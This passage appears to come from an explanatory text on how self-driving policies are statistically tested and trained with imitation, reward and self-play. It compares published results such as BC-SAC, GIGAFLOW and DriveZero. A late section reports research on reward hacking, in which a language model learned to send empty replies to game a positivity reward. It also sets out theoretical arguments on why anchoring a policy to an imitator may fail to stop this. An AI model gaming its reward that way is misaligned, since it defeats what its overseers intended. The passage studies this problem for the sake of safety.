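If the robot fails 10% of the time, the score stays the same on average, since 0.9 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1. If it fails more often, the score tends to fall. In either case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it. The team can therefore stop testing when the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than 10% of the time.

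A robot that never fails reaches 20 after 36 attempts. A test whose length the team fixes in advance needs only 29, but with the seven extra attempts the team can stop at any time. Each failure adds about 19 to the number of successes needed. These numbers are practical for towels and pills, but to show a failure rate of one in a million by either method, the team would need about three million attempts.

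### What simulated trials add

A simulator can run millions of trials overnight without injuring anyone. If none of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but the rate on the road may be very different. Vehicles in replayed recordings don't react to the car being tested, so Waymo uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic does. Those reactions come from a model of other drivers, which may also be wrong.

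Testers can measure this error by reproducing real trials in the simulator. Let d be the share of trials in which the real machine fails but the simulated one succeeds. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also produces or one that it misses, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

If n simulated trials produce no failures, and m separate pairs of real and simulated trials contain no failure that the simulator missed, the rule of three gives

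real failure rate ≤ 3/n + 3/m

The confidence is now at least 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two limits could be wrong. With a billion simulated drives and 300 pairs, the first term is negligible and the second is 1%, which more simulation cannot lower. To support a claim about one death in 18 million drives, testers would need tens of millions of real drives for the comparison, about as many as they would need without a simulator. They can avoid this only by making an assumption about how the simulator's errors arise, such as that it models braking correctly in every situation because it does so in the ones they have checked.

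Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. Engineers can search for the conditions in which a policy fails, such as a particular arrangement of cones and lights, without knowing how common those conditions are. They can then build the same arrangement on a test track and see whether the real car drives into it.

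## Imitation, reward and their combination compared in driving

Engineers who find a policy's failures in a simulator can also train the policy there to avoid them, but only if they write a reward. Since 2022, several teams have run policies trained with imitation, reward or both through the same simulated driving tests, so each signal's contribution can be seen.

### A safety reward added to imitation

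At Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximizes

(expected total reward when the policy drives) + λ × (average of log π(a | x) over the recordings)

The second part is the log-loss from behavior cloning with its sign reversed, weighted by λ. The reward covers only safety. At every step where the car is within 1 metre of another vehicle, the deduction is 1 point minus the gap in metres, so a gap of 40 centimetres gives a deduction of 0.6 points. A similar deduction starts 1 metre inside the road edge and rises to a maximum of 2 points at 1 metre outside it. The reward has no terms for lanes, traffic lights or courtesy, so the car has to learn these from the recordings.

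ChauffeurNet also combined copying with a collision penalty, but its network never drove during training. A BC-SAC car drives in simulation and can end up in situations that no recording covers. The cloning term gives no guidance there, so the car learns from the reward alone.

The team ranked ten-second recordings by difficulty, using a model that predicts whether a Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in the same situation. In the tests, all other road users repeated their recorded movements, and a run failed if the car hit anything or left the road. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of recordings:

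| Training signal | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all recordings | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reward (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest recordings, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55% less often than plain cloning. Across all recordings, adversarial imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC and covered more distance. The reward therefore helped mainly where recordings were scarce.

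It also made the cars slow, because slower cars rarely collide with anything. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little effect on safety, but a large one led to more failures.

Lu and colleagues inspected 40 failures each from BC-SAC and adversarial imitation. BC-SAC clipped another road user in 8 cases and left the road in 2, compared with 16 and 8 for imitation. But in 7 cases it crashed after straying into another lane, which happened in none of the imitation failures. BC-SAC seems to have learned what the reward covered but become somewhat worse at keeping its lane, which the reward left out. In another 15 cases, a replayed car drove into the BC-SAC car, which was no longer where the human driver had been.

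*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, separates imitation and reward more strictly. A network trained by imitation proposes several paths, and a second network learns by trial and error to estimate each path's reward and risk. The car takes the most rewarding path below a risk limit, or the least risky one if none is below it. It can therefore take only paths that the imitation network proposed. Nuro trained the system in simulation and then used it on real cars.

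### GIGAFLOW and its open reproduction

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple trained a driving policy without human driving data. In GIGAFLOW, one policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run would cost under $8,000.

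The reward has terms for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weights on these terms vary at random from one road user to the next, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each road user receives its own weights as an input but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with others whose habits it can't know. This provides some of the variety that recordings of human drivers would.

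Most of this experience is uneventful, so the training program discards up to 80% of it and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Plain cloning, by contrast, gives every recorded decision equal weight.

GIGAFLOW beat the best previous results on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes from nuPlan. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. The developers made these judgments themselves, but they published videos of every case.

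On December 3, 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, released an open reproduction that comes close to the original's scores. All scores below are out of 100:

| System | Trained by | nuPlan, traffic reacts | nuPlan, traffic replayed | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | – | 92 |
| OpenGigaflow | Self-play | 91.8 | 87.5 | 90 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 89.6 | – |
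| PlanT | Imitation | – | – | 81 |
| PDM-Closed | Nothing (hand-written rules) | 92.1 | 92.8 | – |

OpenGigaflow beats the imitation planner by nine points when the surrounding traffic reacts, but loses by two when the traffic replays recordings. Replayed cars move as if the human driver were still there, so staying close to the human's path is the safest choice. This gives imitation an advantage it wouldn't have on a road. Self-play didn't win on a second version of the CARLA test, where OpenGigaflow scored 61, PlanT 62 and a set of hand-written rules 73. *TerraZero* (2026) presents another self-play system, which scored 94.2 on nuPlan with reacting traffic.

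OpenGigaflow's cars drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions (collisions or departures from the road). Charraut and colleagues point out that the cars drove among copies of themselves, on their training maps.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

A driving policy trained in self-play, where it drives with copies of itself, can cooperate perfectly with those copies and still be incompatible with human drivers. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and earn 1 point each. Otherwise they crash and lose 1 point each. Keeping left and keeping right are equally good in self-play, so training may settle on either. A policy that settles on the left never crashes into its copies, but it crashes into every human driver who keeps right.

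A designer can add a rule about which side of the road to use, but drivers also have habits about gaps, speed and who waits for whom. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned reward terms that GIGAFLOW needed to produce natural driving. Their own reward only gives 1 point for reaching the destination and deducts 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and they use a small amount of imitation to supply the conventions.

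They first clone a network from 30 minutes of human driving and freeze it. This network is the anchor, τ. They then train the policy π by self-play to minimize

L(π) = L_RL(π) + λ × average of KL(τ ‖ π) over the situations that π reaches

The first term falls as the policy earns more reward. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's:

KL(τ ‖ π) = sum over actions a of τ(a | x) × log[τ(a | x) / π(a | x)]

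On the narrow road, suppose the anchor keeps right with probability 0.9. A policy that does the same has a KL of 0. One that keeps right with probability 0.1 has a KL of

0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.76

With the team's λ of 0.075, this adds 0.13 to the loss. Copies earn the same reward whether they all keep left or all keep right, so even a small penalty is enough to determine which side they choose.

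For a fixed anchor and a given set of situations, minimizing this KL is the same as cloning the anchor with the log-loss. But BC-SAC applies its cloning term to recorded situations, while the KL term applies to the situations the policy reaches. In this respect the KL term resembles DAgger, with the anchor as an expert available at every step.

On its own, the anchor reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, while the policy it guided did so in 97%. Training with the reward evidently corrected most of the anchor's mistakes.

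The team tested the policies on about 10,000 nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, with the other road users replayed. A collision counted as at-fault if the policy's car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it:

| Method | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
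| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled departures from the road. As a result, the share of scenes completed without any failure barely changed, at 96.7% without the anchor and 96.8% with it. Some departures may be harmless, because 1.2% of human drivers' own paths also counted as leaving the road when the team replayed them using a limited set of simulated actions.

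The remaining collisions were much milder. Self-play alone had 213 at-fault collisions, about 50 of which changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The anchored policy had 62, of which about one was that severe.

Speed probably explains much of this. The training program makes a reward worth 1% less for every step of delay, a common setting in reinforcement learning. Cars trained by self-play alone finished in an average of 38 steps, which makes the goal worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points. The anchored cars took 64 steps and got 0.53. The discount unintentionally rewarded cars for finishing sooner, and the anchor slowed them towards a human pace.

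The method depends more on recordings than the figure of 30 minutes implies, because the maps, starting positions and destinations came from 50,000 recorded scenes. When the team used only ten scenes, the anchored policy caused collisions in 14% of the tests.

On the 200 scenes where road users' paths crossed most often, the anchored policy caused collisions in 2.6% of runs, compared with 4.9% for self-play alone and 2.7% for imitation. Its lead over imitation almost disappears in the scenes that require the most coordination.

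### DriveZero and the recorded drivers

Imitation can't normally do much better than the expert, but a policy trained on a reward has no such limit. In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi describes a policy that outscored the recorded human drivers on nuPlan. This policy, DriveRL, learned by trial and error in scenes built from recordings, which supplied the starting positions and destinations but no actions to copy. If a step contains no serious event such as a collision, its reward is

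(bonus for reaching the goal) + (product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort) / 110

Each score is between 0 and 1, and a run has 110 steps. Because the scores are multiplied together, a high comfort score can't make up for a safety score of zero.

| Scenes | Human path, traffic replayed | DriveRL, traffic replayed | Human path, traffic reacts | DriveRL, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
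| Standard | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
| Random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

In the test with reacting traffic, the "human" is a recorded path that stays the same even when the other cars respond differently, whereas a real driver would respond to them. The large margins on the right therefore don't show that DriveRL handles reacting traffic better than people do. The comparison with replayed traffic is fairer, and DriveRL leads there by half a point to four points.

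The team then trained a policy that sees only camera images to copy DriveRL's paths. With extra simulated scenes, it scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human drivers. The components of the score explain how:

| | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Margin before a collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Camera policy | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 |

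The camera policy did worse on all three safety measures but scored higher overall because it made more progress. A benchmark that weighted collisions more heavily could reverse the ranking. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitated although the road looked clear. Some of those drivers may have been wasting time, but others may have seen something the recording lacks.

One experiment compared human and machine teachers directly. The same camera network scored 93.9 after copying human paths and 93.6 after copying DriveRL's. It reached 94.4 only when DriveRL also demonstrated routes to destinations that the human driver hadn't chosen. The differences are small, but they suggest that DriveRL was no better to copy than a person, and that its advantage was its ability to demonstrate any route on request.

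Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet in city traffic and published a video, but no mileage or incident figures. In a closed-loop simulator with camera images, the camera policy scored 46.6 out of 100 and the best imitation-trained policy in that comparison scored 38.1, so both are far from reliable there.

### What the simulated scores assume

Most of the policies compared above take the positions of nearby road users as input instead of camera images, so their scores barely reflect errors in perception. Scenes in nuPlan and Waymo's recordings last only 8 to 15 seconds, so errors that build up over minutes don't appear.

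The results depend heavily on how other road users behave. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars directly against replayed traffic. These cars caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes when tested with replayed traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, because they had partly adapted to the way replayed traffic behaves.

Benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations, but it penalizes hard braking and rewards progress, so a car can gain points by running a red light. A policy trained by imitation may lose points on nuPlan for stopping at red lights as its human experts did.

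The absolute failure rates are very high by the standards of real roads. Ten thousand scenes of nine seconds make 25 hours of driving, so an at-fault rate of 0.7% means about 70 collisions, or roughly one every 20 minutes. Some happen because replayed cars cut in without reacting, and most of the impacts are light. The test can rank training methods, but it can't show that any is safe enough for public roads.

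### Can an imitator contain a reward-seeking policy?

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that anchoring a policy to an imitator of people does not reliably prevent reward hacking. The imitator is only a model of the people it copies, so a policy that stays close to it might still do things those people never do.

Suppose the recorded drivers would never swerve around a stop line, as some of the self-play cars in Tartu did. Limited data can't rule out the swerve, so an imitator might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always swerves is then at a distance KL(policy ‖ imitator) of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator. A large enough reward can outweigh that distance, even though the policy's distance from the real drivers is infinite.

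Unfamiliar situations make this worse. An open-minded imitator has to consider that drivers might behave normally until some new event and then do whatever earns the most reward. No recording is evidence against this, because the event has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any such event, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward while staying within a limited total distance from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward. More demonstrations don't directly change the limit, but they leave fewer simple events that are still new. That improvement is extremely slow, and Cohen and colleagues note that self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

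One experiment tested the idea on a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its total distance from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 per conversation. The model learned to send empty replies, because an empty exchange counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first empty replies added a lot to the distance, but the original model then predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing.

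The policy's total KL divergence from the imitator matters more than the average per decision. A limit of 0.01 nats per decision allows a total of 60 nats over the 6,000 decisions of a ten-minute drive. That is enough for the policy to commit to a course of action that the imitator gives a probability of e⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10²⁶.

There are several replies to this argument:

- The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and their experiment supports only parts of the argument.
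- The danger depends on the reward. The argument assumes that nearly maximal reward means bad behavior, which is much more plausible for a policy with many ways to influence its own reward than for a car with a nine-second task.
- The imitator's memory matters. Cornelisse and colleagues used an anchor without memory, which doesn't come to expect odd behavior merely because it has gone on for a while. A car on the wrong side of the road keeps paying the penalty as long as the anchor would steer back. But the anchor may have no useful preference in a place where its human experts never drove.

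Cornelisse and colleagues also measure the distance in the opposite direction, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to their method. This isn't reassuring, because their version penalizes a policy heavily for abandoning human habits but only lightly for adding an occasional dangerous action. If the policy takes an action 10% of the time that the anchor never takes, KL(anchor ‖ policy) can be as low as log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. In the direction that Cohen and colleagues analyze, the distance would be infinite.

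Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, use the stricter direction, with a large imitation model as the anchor. That version can be too strict if the anchor is overconfident. When an anchor's steering follows a bell curve, the penalty includes

(difference in steering)² / (2 × spread²)

A difference of 2 degrees adds 2 to the penalty if the anchor's spread is 1 degree, but 200 if the spread is 0.1 degrees. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that as the spread shrank towards zero, the penalties grew very large, training became unstable and performance got worse.

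Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator described earlier, which asks for help when unsure. As long as its guarantee holds, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, so a policy that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to the expert. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Nuro's method of choosing among proposed paths is easier to build, but it contains the policy only if the imitator never proposes a dangerous path that the risk estimate misses.

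### Which parts of driving each signal supplies

A car learns to recover better from reward and practice than from imitation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two policies with the same network design that start near the road edge. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the one trained by behavior cloning drifts off the road. This is a single example, but it fits the BC-SAC results, and self-play gives a car frequent practice in such positions.

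Imitation is better at teaching conventions, such as how fast to drive and how much room to leave. Sisask and colleagues report that one of the main failures of their self-play cars was relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Cars trained by self-play with an anchor kept longer distances, yielded at junctions and avoided cutting in. Imitation scored highest on a test of realism, at 0.755, compared with 0.725 for anchored self-play and 0.680 for self-play alone, but the anchored policy caused the fewest collisions.

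Both imitation and reward can teach a driving policy to obey traffic law. GIGAFLOW's reward penalized running red lights and stop signs. BC-SAC had no such penalty, yet only one of its 40 inspected failures involved running a red light, so it had probably learned to stop from the recordings. A written rule is easier to check and to update when the law changes, but recordings also cover exceptions that nobody thought to write down. Imitation can also replace the reward for reaching the destination. Chang and colleagues found that, with a strong imitator, they could drop that reward without losing performance.

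Neither signal determines how much weight the other should get, so the engineers who set λ have to judge this themselves. In 10,000 scenes, raising λ from 0 to 0.075 prevented about 140 at-fault collisions but added about 80 departures from the road. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what lies beside the road.
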